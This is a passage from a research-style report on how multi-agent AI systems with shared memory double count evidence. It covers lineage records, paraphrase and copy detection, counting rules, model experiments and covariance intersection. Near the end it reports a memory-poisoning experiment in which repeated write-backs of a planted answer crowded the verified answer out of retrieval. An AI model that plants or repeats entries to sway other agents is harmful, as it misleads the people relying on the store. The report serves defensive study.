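The repetition tests also don't account for the fact that the agents that write to and read from shared memory often run on the same model. Kawada and Kellis identified the wrong answer that each model gave most often, then showed it to the model as a suggestion. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common error in 65% of trials, compared with 6% for comparable wrong values. A single entry by an agent built on the same model may therefore persuade a reader without being restated, and its lineage would correctly show one source.

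## Whether shared origin can be detected after paraphrase

Similarity measures estimate whether two entries say the same thing. To prevent double counting, a program needs to know whether they come from the same place, which is a separate question. Combining the two gives four cases, shown here for the shipment due by 1 March:

| Wording | Origin | Example | Result of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Two agents store the sales representative's sentence word for word | Correct: one entry remains |
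| Same | Different | The dispatcher and the port clerk each report "parts will not arrive by 1 March" | Wrong: a witness disappears |
| Different | Same | One agent notes the sales representative's message, and another turns it into an assembly schedule | Wrong: one source still counts twice |
| Different | Different | The dispatcher says the truck leaves on 4 March, and the port clerk says the container is still at sea | Correct: both entries remain |

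Merging therefore fails when separate sources use the same words, and when one source's words change along the way.

A better way of comparing texts can't remove the first problem, because the texts may be identical. Suppose a store contains the sentence "parts will not arrive by 1 March" twice, with no source for either. If one entry is a copy and the source is right 65% of the time, the probability of a delay is 65%. If two people found out separately, it is 78%. The program has the same text in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The best compromise, about 71%, is 6 points too high in one case and 6 too low in the other. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no rule can avoid this kind of error if it uses only the reports and their accuracy. Knowing how common copies are would improve the guess on average, but it wouldn't show whether a particular entry is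 a copy.

### What an extra report adds

Bara takes the term "Sybil" from computer security, where a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. An epistemic Sybil is a report that looks like further support but adds no information. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports that a system has already accepted and Z a new report. Z is an epistemic Sybil relative to R if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much, on average, Z would reduce uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. A system is resistant if adding such a report leaves its belief unchanged. For Bara, the quantity to protect is the new information in each report, so confidence should not rise merely because there are more agents, reports or ways of wording them.

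Whether a report counts as an epistemic Sybil depends on what information the system already has. The planning agent's summary gives a reader new information about the delivery date only if the reader hasn't seen the original note. Shared origin alone doesn't make a report an epistemic Sybil, because a second reading of the same document may add a detail that the first left out.

If E is the original evidence and Y is any set of reports made only from it, then I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E), so the reports still cannot contain more information about Θ than the evidence did. Bara notes, however, that a language-model agent told only to paraphrase may correct a mistake using something it learned in training, which adds information to its entry that did not come from the recorded source.

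Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to one small language model, which read memos about the revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave one division's sales directly, a second division's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to calculate the total. Each memo's total also differed from the true revenue by a random amount, so rereading one memo could never remove all the error.

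Two programs then each combined the model's reports into a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. One treated every report as independent, and the other used the record of which memo each report came from. In the first experiment, which covered 300 companies, all the reports on a company came from a single memo. As the number of reports rose from 1 to 32, the share of ranges containing the true revenue fell from 94.0% to 26.3% for the program that assumed independence. For the program that used the record, the share never fell below 85.0%.

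The second experiment kept the number of reports at 16 and increased the number of memos:

| Memos behind the 16 reports | Correct ranges, assuming independence | Correct ranges, using lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 86.0% |
| 16 | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Both rows had the same number of reports, so the overconfidence in the first row must come from the reports' shared origin. When each report had its own memo, lineage made no difference.

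Even with lineage, the ranges for a single memo were somewhat too narrow, mainly because the model tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread a memo. Bara estimated the correlation between these errors at 0.72. Accounting for this correlation brought the share of correct ranges to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to test this correction after seeing the simpler calculation fail, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of companies.

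### Changing the wording without changing the origin

A further experiment varied wording and origin separately, reproducing the four cases in the opening table. For each of 200 companies, four reports came from either one memo or four. Software then replaced the model's explanation in each report with ready-made text, so that the four explanations looked either alike or different, but left the revenue estimates unchanged. A deduplication program compared the explanations, grouped the similar ones and treated each group as one report.

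Making the explanations look different raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Increasing the number of memos from one to four raised it by only 0.040, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The program wrongly merged 62% of the pairs from different memos that looked alike and wrongly kept apart 85% of the pairs from the same memo that looked different. No other similarity threshold brought the worse of the two error rates below 85%.

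These errors also affected the revenue estimates. When all four reports came from one memo, changing only the wording reduced the share of correct ranges by 12.5 percentage points.

However, the near-zero effect of origin was almost inevitable. The software that supplied the explanations never read the reports, so the texts contained no trace of the memo behind them. The experiment shows how a merging program behaves when the wording gives no clue to origin, but not how often that happens. Bara describes it as a deliberately artificial stress test. Real paraphrases usually keep some details of the original, and a program can look for those.

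### Details that survive rewording

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* tests this approach on news articles. A rewrite changes the sentences but usually keeps the names, dates and figures, while a reporter who covers the same event separately tends to introduce new ones. The researchers therefore measured a later report's novelty relative to an earlier one:

novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later report

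The items are quoted passages and named entities, such as people, places, dates and amounts. If a report has ten items and three are missing from the earlier article, its novelty is 0.3. The program flags any report with a novelty below 0.4 as a copy.

| Later report | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details added | 74% |
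| Another outlet's article based on the same source | 17% |
| Independent article about the same event | 1% |

A standard duplicate detector that looks for shared five-word sequences caught none of the 600 plain rewrites. With thresholds that flagged 5% of a mixed set of comparison articles, the best embedding model caught 75% of phi4's rewrites, compared with 91% for the novelty test.

Shared origin can therefore still be detected after a language model paraphrases a text, at least when the model is told to keep every name and number, as these models were. The test did much worse on articles written by journalists, recognising only 11 of the 63 pairs that two of the researchers had traced to a common source, such as an agency story or press release. Journalists who rewrite a press release often add a local name or another figure, which makes the article look independent.

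Agents' entries fall between these two situations. An agent that condenses a message is closer to the rewriting models, but its entries are much shorter than news articles. The only item in "parts will not arrive by 1 March" is the date. If the dispatcher's and the port clerk's entries are both that sentence, the later one has a novelty of zero, and the program wrongly flags it as a copy. The test works better on long entries, such as reports on documents.

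### Sources that copied one another earlier

A lineage record starts when software takes in an item, so it doesn't cover earlier copying. Suppose the dispatcher and the port clerk both got their information solely from the same shipping bulletin. The store correctly records two messages from two people and counts two objections, which gives a 35% probability of delivery by 1 March. But there is only one independent report on each side, so the probability is 50%.

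This is common in news. The researchers behind *Copies Are Not Confirmations* took 200,000 English-language articles published between 2017 and 2019 and looked for near-copies at other outlets. They found one for 18.9% of the articles. Their sample contained only about 28% of the full collection, so it must have missed many copies whose counterparts were elsewhere. They also sorted 150 of the detected pairs by the reason for the match:

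| Reason | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Story from the same news agency | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Licensed content | 22 |
| Same press release or statement | 8 |
| Republished by an aggregator | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

The false matches came from shared boilerplate such as login pages. Ignoring lines that appeared in many articles removed nearly all of these matches from the labelled sample and left the overall figure at 18.9%. A research agent that stores articles from several outlets would therefore often record separate root sources for one story. False stories spread this way too. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and reports of a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

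Comparing texts as they enter the store can close part of this gap. The detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, and software could record those links in the lineage. But if an article has ten such reprints, the chance of missing at least one is 57% (1 − 0.92¹⁰), and each missed reprint becomes a new root source.

### Links lost in a summary or transfer

Even a complete lineage record can lose links when text leaves the system. Suppose the purchasing office emails its weekly digest to the sales department, whose agents use a different store. The software there records the email as a root source. If the sales representative's original message reaches the same store by another route, the store will have two root sources for one report.

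A summary can also lose the links between statements and their sources if it gives only one list of sources for several statements. To preserve these links, each statement has to carry the identifiers of its own sources into the next system. If the identifiers are missing, the receiving software should mark the origin as unknown so that the entry doesn't count as independent support.

Companies may not want to share such identifiers, which could reveal a confidential informant or supplier. Bara suggests using cryptography to prove, without naming the sources, that two reports have no recorded source in common. This is only a proposal, and it would not uncover sources that someone left out of the record. If independent reports carry more weight, people and agents also have a reason to conceal what they copied.

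### Models that make the same mistakes

Lineage also can't reveal errors that agents share because their models are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Collection of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
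| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would often give the same ones. It is more informative to compare pairs of models. In the Hugging Face results, agreement on errors was 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Using models from several companies therefore helps less than it might seem, especially if all of them are strong.

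*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger agreement. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

These models answered from what they had learned in training, whereas agents with a shared memory often report what a document says. Sharing a model may do less harm in that case. In Bara's second experiment, the same model read 16 different memos, and treating its reports as independent gave nearly correct ranges. Sharing a model is riskier when agents rely on background knowledge or misread a phrase in the same way.

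A lineage record can include the name of the model that wrote each entry, but the name alone doesn't determine how much to discount the entry. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested a rule under which agents with the same base model shared one vote. The test used 13 agents built on five base models. Six of them were built on Llama 3.2, so each of those had a sixth of a vote. On 160 general-knowledge questions, the rule raised accuracy from 62.4% under majority voting to 71.6%.

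The rule worked because those six agents were also the least accurate. Berti-Equille repeated the test with hundreds of smaller groups of agents. Sharing votes beat majority voting in 98% of the randomly chosen groups where the largest family of agents was not the most accurate one, but did worse in 84% of those where it was. Neither of the two statistics Berti-Equille tried could distinguish these cases without known answers. With 20 known answers, picking the single best agent worked better than sharing votes.

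### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

Another method infers copying from patterns of agreement, without needing similar wording or a log. As Li, Wang and colleagues note, the copying has to be inferred because nobody observed it. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed the method for websites that take data from one another without saying so. Two accurate sources will often agree because a question has only one true answer, but independent sources should rarely make the same mistake because there are many ways to be wrong.

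Suppose two tracking services each gave an arrival date for ten past shipments. Each service is wrong 20% of the time when it works independently, and there are ten equally likely wrong dates for each shipment. Before comparing them, the office thinks there is a 20% chance that one service copies the other, and that a copier takes 80% of its dates from the original. The formula in *Integrating Conflicting Data* then gives these probabilities for a single shipment:

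| The two services give | If independent | If one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct date | 0.640 | 0.768 | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same wrong date | 0.004 | 0.161 | Multiplied by 40.2 |
| Different dates | 0.356 | 0.071 | Divided by 5 |

Suppose that the services agree on eight dates and differ on two. The initial odds of copying are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If all eight shared dates are correct, the odds become 0.25 × 1.2⁸ / 5², or about 0.04, and the probability of copying is 4%. If six are correct and two are wrong, the odds become 0.25 × 1.2⁶ × 40.2² / 5², or about 48, and the probability is 98%. The services agree equally often in both cases, so the higher probability is due to the two shared mistakes.

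In this example, the office knows the true dates. When the true answers are unknown, Dong and colleagues alternate between estimating who copies and estimating what is true. They illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copied a third, and a majority vote got three of the five employers wrong. The first round gave an 87% probability of dependence between two sources that shared three answers, and 99% for each pair among the copiers and their original. The program then discounted the likely copies, chose the best-supported employers, and estimated again. The 87% estimate dropped to 18% because the three shared answers now looked correct, while the others stayed at 97% or above. This method got four employers right, and all five when it also estimated each source's accuracy.

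They also applied the method to author lists from 877 online bookstores. For 100 books whose covers they could check, majority voting found the correct authors 71% of the time. Discounting likely copies raised this to 83%, and also considering each store's accuracy and similar spellings raised it to 89%. They had no record of which stores had copied, so the test is stronger evidence for the author lists the method chose than for any particular copying link it inferred.

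The method requires a lot of data, so it can't be used on a single report about one delivery. The sources must have answered many of the same questions, and some of their answers must be wrong. Among the roughly 385,000 pairs of bookstores, fewer than 1% had ten or more books in common. Each question also needs several possible wrong answers. If the tracking services had reported only whether each shipment would be late, two shared mistakes would have raised the probability of copying to about one in three instead of 98%.

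Shared mistakes are also a less reliable sign of copying for language models, because models often choose the same tempting wrong answer without any contact. The inferred dependence between their answers may still be real, but a designer who attributes it to copying will look for a link between the agents that doesn't exist.

A more serious problem arises when most agents are dependent. The program then treats their shared answer as true, so it finds no shared mistakes and doesn't discount them. Berti-Equille tested this by adding artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each science question. Discounting agents for shared mistakes left accuracy at about 46%. When records showed that the artificial agents had the same base model, splitting one vote among them kept accuracy at about 86%. Without that record, discounting agents that often agreed, whether right or wrong, achieved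 about 72%.

A purchasing office could avoid this circularity by using deliveries that have already arrived, because their true dates are known. But it would still need a long enough history for each source.

### What each remedy can repair

The three remedies cover different failures:

| Failure | Recording lineage | Merging similar entries | Showing sources to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent rewords an entry | Works if the parents are on record | Works only if enough of the wording or detail remains | Works if the labels are correct and the model uses them |
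| Separate sources use the same words | Keeps them apart | Causes the error | Can keep them apart |
| Sources copied one another before an agent read them | Misses it unless a check at intake finds the copy | Catches close copies | Helps if the text credits the original |
| A transfer removes the links | Can't restore them | Catches close copies | Has no correct label to show |
| Agents' models make the same mistakes | Identifies the model but not the size of the shared error | Doesn't help | Identifies the model but not the size of the shared error |

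A long record of past answers can reveal some of the dependence in the last three rows, especially if the true answers are known. Without such a record, no remedy can detect that two people paraphrased the same unrecorded source, or that sources agreed on a false claim in advance. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* simulated two outlets that coordinated on each lie without copying one another's text. The news judge phi4 accepted 60% of these lies, whether or not the software had removed detected copies. In the purchasing office, an agent would have to ask the dispatcher and the port clerk how they know about the delay, or check the container's location itself.

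## How much evidence is lost when each source counts once

The count-once rule loses no evidence when every later entry from a source is a restatement. In the shipment example, an agent can ignore the summary, the schedule and the digest and still have everything the sales representative said about the delivery date. The rule loses evidence when agents go back to the source themselves. For example, two separate readings of the carrier's tracking file that agree put the probability of delivery at 94%, but the rule leaves it at 86%. The second reading can't rule out a mistake in the file, so the two readings together provide more evidence than one independent report but less than two independent reports.

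To measure such losses in general, Shao and colleagues built yes-or-no problems simple enough for a program to calculate the exact probabilities. They compared these probabilities with the answers of several counting rules and six language models.

### What a second and third report are worth

Each problem has a hidden answer, yes or no, and two sources. Each source has its own reading of the answer, like a document that states a date, and three reports pass that reading on, like notes by three agents who have each read the document. A report can therefore be wrong because the source was wrong or because the report reversed what the source said. If s is the probability that the source's reading is right and e is the probability that a report reverses it, a single report is right with probability

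r = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e.

The second term covers the lucky case in which a report reverses a wrong reading. Shao and colleagues fixed r at 0.65 and varied the share of the error that came from the source. That share determines the dependence δ, which they define as the correlation between whether one report from a source is correct and whether another report from the same source is correct.

| Dependence δ | Source's reading is right (s) | Report reverses it (e) | Three agreeing reports are worth | Probability of yes, from even odds |
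|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 independent reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 | 65% |

In the top row, the reports share a source but are still independent once the true answer is fixed. This would happen if three agents read a bad scan of a perfectly accurate file, so that every mistake came from the reading. In the bottom row, each report repeats the source exactly, so the second and third are effectively copies of the first. By the same definition, the tracking file has a dependence of about 0.25.

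The value 1.70 comes from asking how likely three reports of yes from one source are under each answer. With δ = 0.3:

- If the answer is yes, the probability is s(1 − e)³ + (1 − s)e³, or about 0.387.
- If the answer is no, it is (1 − s)(1 − e)³ + se³, or about 0.135.

The three reports therefore multiply the odds of yes by 0.387/0.135, or about 2.87. One independent report multiplies them by 0.65/0.35, or 1.857. The three are worth w independent reports, where 1.857ʷ = 2.87, so w = ln 2.87 / ln 1.857 = 1.70. Clemen and Winkler's formula for correlated reports gives a slightly higher value, 1.88, because it assumes normally distributed errors.

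The second agreeing report adds most of the extra evidence. At a dependence of 0.3, it adds 0.53 of an independent report and the third adds 0.18. At a dependence of 0.6, they add 0.24 and 0.03. A third agent rereading a document therefore rarely adds much evidence if the main risk is that the document itself is wrong.

Dependence between a source's reports affects their value as evidence only when they all agree. Suppose two say yes and one says no. If the answer is yes, the probability of this pattern is s(1 − e)²e + (1 − s)e²(1 − e), which simplifies to e(1 − e)r. If the answer is no, it is e(1 − e)(1 − r). The ratio of the two is r/(1 − r), the same as for one independent report, at every level of dependence below 1. (At 1, a source's reports never disagree.)

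### What each counting rule gets wrong

A program can give each source a single vote by keeping its earliest report and dropping the rest, or by counting the majority of its reports as one. The sample prompt in Shao and colleagues' study shows how much this choice matters. In it, one source has three reports of yes, the other has two of yes and one of no, the dependence is 0.3, and the prior odds are even.

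| Rule | Independent reports in favour of yes | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1.70 + 1 | 84% |
| Count every report | 3 + 1 | 92% |
| Count each source's majority | 1 + 1 | 78% |
| Keep the earliest, if the divided source's earliest report is a yes | 1 + 1 | 78% |
| Keep the earliest, if it is the no | 1 − 1 | 50% |

If the no arrives first, the rule of keeping only the earliest report discards the combined evidence for yes from the other five. Over many problems with a dependence of 0, about 68% of sources give divided reports, and in a third of those the earliest report is in the minority. The rule therefore counts about 23% of all sources for the side that most of their reports oppose.

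Shao and colleagues scored each rule by squaring the difference between its probability and the exact one, then averaging over all possible outcomes of the six reports, with prior probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. The square root of this error is how far off the rule typically is, so an error of 0.0447 means about 21 percentage points.

| Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
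| Keep the earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Count every report | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count each report as one fifth | 0.0418 | 0.0228 | 0.0131 | 0.0043 |

The last rule, adapted from another proposal, applies a fixed discount to overlapping sources. It does about as badly as keeping the earliest report, because a discount that doesn't vary with how dependent the sources are will be wrong most of the time.

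Keeping only the earliest report does worse than counting every report when the dependence is 0 or 0.3, but better when it is 0.6 or 1. The majority rule already does better than counting every report at 0.3, and its largest error is the smallest among the four methods. A designer who doesn't know the dependence therefore has good reason to prefer the majority rule to keeping the earliest report.

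The Brier score measures these errors together with the uncertainty that no rule can remove. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. A perfect reasoner with all six reports would average 0.133, 0.154, 0.166 and 0.178 at the four levels of dependence. Adding the error of the rule that keeps the earliest report gives 0.178 at every level, the score of an agent with only two independent reports. The rule therefore guarantees the accuracy of one report per source but never improves on it. Counting every report can do worse, scoring 0.207 at full dependence, hardly better than the 0.208 of an agent that ignores the reports and repeats the prior.

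The error from removing reports with identical wording depends on how the reports are phrased. When all the reports used one standard sentence, this rule's error at a dependence of 0 was 0.0685, larger than any in the table. With the same evidence but a different sentence in each report, the rule removed nothing and the error was 0.

In a shared store, the majority rule can count restatements of one reading as separate evidence. The main test could not show this weakness because every report in it was a separate reading. Suppose one agent misreads the tracking file as "yes", three others restate its note, and a fifth opens the file and finds a "no". A majority vote over all five entries gives "yes" by four to one. If software first uses the lineage to remove the restatements, one reading remains on each side, and the tie shows that the agent needs to check the file again. The "kind of derivation"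 field in the lineage record is enough to separate readings from restatements, if it is filled in correctly.

When several entries restate the same report, keeping the earliest is often the better choice, because it is closest to the source and may be the only one that keeps a condition such as customs clearance. When the entries are separate readings, the earliest has no such advantage. Shao and colleagues also point out that keeping the earliest entry gives the source's whole vote to its first report, so anyone who controls the order in which reports arrive can choose which one counts.

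### Telling a model to count each source once

The same study tested whether this instruction improves a language model's judgment. Each model received 2,976 problems, 744 at each level of dependence. The prompt explained how the reports arose, gave the values of s, e, r and δ, and marked the source of every report. The model had to reply with a probability. One version of the prompt added a count-once instruction to use only each source's earliest original report, treat it as right with probability r, and ignore the source's other lines. All six reports stayed in the prompt.

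The table shows how much the instruction reduced each model's error, measured the same way as for the rules above. A negative number means the error grew. An answer "matched the rule" if it was within 0.001 of the probability that results from following the instruction.

| Model | Answers that matched the rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
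| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94% | −0.030 | −0.007 | +0.010 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23% | +0.014 | +0.002 | +0.005 | +0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6% | +0.003 | +0.005 | +0.030 | +0.078 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.4% | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.013 | +0.043 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had almost no error before the instruction. They followed it perfectly, so their answers then had the rule's full error. If they had used those answers to choose between yes and no, the instruction would have lowered their accuracy by about 7 percentage points at a dependence of 0.

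The instruction is meant for models that overcount, and Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted at every level of dependence. Without the instruction, it treated three agreeing reports from one source as worth 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 independent ones as dependence rose from 0 to full, when the correct values are 3, 1.70, 1.27 and 1. With the instruction, its error was close to the rule's own error at every level. At full dependence, its typical error fell from 18 percentage points to 3. At a dependence of 0, Haiku followed the instruction just as closely but became less accurate, because the rule causes more error there than Haiku's overcounting did.

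GPT-6 Luna improved at a dependence of 0 while hardly ever doing what it was told. Its main fault was caution: without the instruction, more than half its answers simply repeated the prior. The rule's answer differed from the prior in 415 of the 744 problems at this level, and Luna matched it in one of them. Its error still fell from 0.079 to 0.065. To see how, let q be the model's answer, f the answer under the rule and b the exact probability. Then

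(q − b)² = (f − b)² + (q − f)² + 2(q − f)(f − b).

The three terms are the rule's own error, the model's distance from the rule, and a term that is negative when the model departs from the rule toward the correct answer. For Luna, they average 0.044, 0.034 and −0.013, which sum to 0.065. A developer who checks only whether the model follows the instruction measures only the second term. At a dependence of 0, Luna ranks last of these four models by compliance but first by improvement.

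Luna's gain is clearly above zero only at that level, with a 95% interval of 0.006 to 0.022. The intervals at the other three levels include zero. The prompt for Qwen and Gemma was slightly different, and their figures have no intervals. They gained the most at full dependence, which makes sense because they overcounted there, treating three copies of a reading as 3.4 and 5.5 independent reports.

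The researchers also tested a milder text, the dependence-aware note. It contains no numbers and states that a copy or rewording adds nothing, that the value of separate reports depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. For the four Claude and GPT models, the note never raised the error by more than 0.0002, but it rarely helped much. At full dependence it reduced Haiku's error by 0.003, a tenth of the reduction from the count-once instruction. The note reduced Gemma's error at every level of dependence, by 0.004 to 0.016. Rearranging the reports under source headings, with no instruction, made little difference on average to the Claude and GPT models, but it nearly doubled Gemma's error at full dependence.

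So an instruction that helps one model can make its replacement's forecasts worse. A purchasing office that upgraded from Haiku to Opus could use past deliveries to decide whether to keep the count-once instruction. It would run Opus on the entries that were in the store before each delivery, once with the instruction and once without, and compare the average Brier scores. It wouldn't need to know the dependence, because the unavoidable part of the score is the same in both runs and cancels out.

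Such a test should use the agents' exact prompt. When Shao and colleagues later told Haiku to answer without showing its reasoning, the share of its uninstructed answers within 0.001 of the correct probability fell from 38% to 8%.

### What the models knew in advance

Every model in this study received a statement that its sources were right 74.9% of the time and had a dependence of 0.3, along with a perfect record of which report came from which source. No agent in a purchasing office is given those two figures. The results show how well models combine evidence when its quality has already been measured for them.

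An exploratory run on 998 of the problems withheld s, e and δ and described the dependence only as low, moderate, high or very high. Opus now gave the exact probability in 319 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, compared with all 998 before. Yet their weights stayed close to the correct ones:

| Worth of three agreeing reports | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.86 | 1.36 |
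| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.28 | 2.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A rough verbal label was enough for the two strongest models, Opus and Sol, to treat the two levels of dependence differently, while Haiku treated them nearly alike. The researchers did not repeat the count-once instruction in this run, so nobody has measured how much it would have changed the results. It would probably still have hurt Opus and Sol when dependence was low, because they did well without it.

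The study also involved no memory store. Each problem came in a fresh prompt containing six one-sentence reports, such as "The state is 1", always three per source. Agents didn't have to retrieve anything, no links were missing, and no two notes on the same document mentioned different details. In a real store, the loss from counting each source once could be larger, because a second reading of a contract may supply a clause that the first left out. It could also be smaller, if most entries in a family are restatements. Designers therefore most need to know how often agents reread a source and how often they merely reword each other's notes, which can't be learned from this study.

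### Covariance intersection

Robotics engineers have worked on unknown dependence for much longer. Two robots that exchange position estimates can easily treat the same measurements as new evidence, because one robot's estimate already includes the other's measurements. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this among the causes of double counting, along with reliance on the same map. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in groups of robots and sensors.

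The standard answer is covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann published in 1997. It combines two estimates without any knowledge of how their errors are related. Suppose that two agents estimate the shipment's arrival date, one as 3 March and the other as 5 March, each with a variance of 4, which is a standard deviation of two days. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance. If the errors are independent, the precisions add up: 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the combined variance is 2. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead. For a single number, the combined variance v is given by

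1/v = w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the two variances and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The combined estimate uses the same weights:

x = v[wx₁/v₁ + (1 − w)x₂/v₂].

With w = 0.5, the two agents' estimates combine to 4 March, with a variance of 4. The second estimate changes the date but doesn't make the agents any more confident.

This is safe because the true variance of the average is 2(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two errors, so it can't exceed 4. An agent that assumes independence reports a variance of 2, which is half the true value if both estimates came from the same email. Engineers call a method consistent if it never understates the uncertainty. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that covariance intersection is consistent for any choice of w, but that its results are pessimistic because it treats all the data as totally correlated and can't use any independent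 information they contain. If the two agents had asked different people, covariance intersection would give a 95% range of about four days either side of the estimated arrival date, when just under three would have been enough.

In this example, covariance intersection behaves like the count-once rule and gives two agreeing sources the confidence of one. It can be even stricter when the variances are unequal, because minimizing the combined variance then puts all the weight on the more precise estimate and the other has no effect.

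Its advantage appears when the estimates cover several quantities. Suppose the office wants to know the arrival date and the number of crates. One agent knows the date well, with a variance of 1, and the number poorly, with a variance of 9. For another agent, the two variances are reversed.

| Method | Variance for the date | Variance for the number of crates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first agent's estimates | 1 | 9 |
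| Covariance intersection with w = 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Assume independence | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Gustafsson and Hendeby make this comparison in their course slides on combining estimates. They describe keeping one estimate and ignoring the other as very conservative, and recommend covariance intersection as the less conservative choice. In the table, covariance intersection avoids the very poor estimate of the crates, although both of its variances are twice what they would be if the agents were independent and the office knew it. In shared memory, one entry per source may therefore be too few when the entries cover different things. For example, a rule that keeps the note with the best date could discard the only good count of the crates.

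Sources disagree somewhat about how much evidence this caution loses in practice. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes the loss as modest. Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck, in *Inverse Covariance Intersection*, find the method potentially too conservative and study a less conservative alternative. They argue that keeping track of everything optimal combination requires is too difficult, but that methods that do without it discard too much. A designer choosing between full lineage records and a simple count-once rule faces much the same problem.

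Partial knowledge of the dependence can recover some of the loss. A variant called split covariance intersection separates the part of the error that is known to be independent from the part whose correlation is unknown. Suppose that two agents estimate the arrival date from the same document, and that each estimate has a variance of 4, of which 3 comes from the document and 1 from the agent's own reading. Averaging the two estimates leaves the document's 3 unchanged and halves the variance from reading to 0.5, so the combined variance is 3.5. This lies between the 4 of ordinary covariance intersection and the 2 that an agent would calculate if it assumed independence. But the method requires knowing how the error divides, and a lineage record shows only that the document is shared. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, regard fusion with no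 knowledge of the correlation as a mature topic and fusion with partial knowledge as an active area of research. Shao and colleagues have not yet calculated the error of such conservative rules on their yes-or-no problems, so no direct comparison with the majority rule exists.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that robots, where possible, exchange what their latest measurements added instead of their complete estimates, because the additions are closer to independent. It recommends covariance intersection only as a fallback. An agent with a shared store can similarly write "read the tracking file on Thursday: arrival 1 March" and leave out the overall judgment it formed from that reading and everyone else's notes. A later agent can then decide how much weight to give the second reading. If the entry said "delivery confirmed" instead, that agent would first have to work out how much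 of the confidence came from the file.

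## What happens to minority and conflicting evidence

In the shipment example, the objections to delivery by 1 March are a minority of the entries but come from a majority of the sources. Five entries trace back to the sales representative (A), who said yes, and one each to the dispatcher (B) and the port clerk (C), who said no. A good remedy for double counting would ensure that the reading model receives both objections, but the same remedies can also remove an objection or hide that two people made it.

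### How restatements crowd out objections

When the retriever returns five entries, the model's answer depends on which ones they are as well as on how it counts them.

| Retrieved list | Probability of yes, counting entries | Probability of yes, counting sources |
|---|---|---|
| Five from A | 96% | 65% |
| Four from A, one from B | 86% | 50% |
| Three from A, one each from B and C | 65% | 35% |
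| One each from A, B and C | 35% | 35% |

If all five entries come from A, even a model that counts sources perfectly arrives at 65%, because it never receives the objections. Allowing only one entry per source family restores B and C and leaves two places for other material, but only if the software applies this rule before cutting the list to five.

Li, Yao and colleagues measured this crowding in their experiment with planted answers. After they added the verified answer to memory, the retriever returned it for every question if the planted answer had not been written back. After six write-backs of the planted answer, the retriever failed to return the verified answer for about 20% of the questions in three memory systems and 31% in the fourth. Accuracy fell by more than these retrieval failures would explain, so the model probably also answered some questions wrong when the verified answer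 was retrieved.

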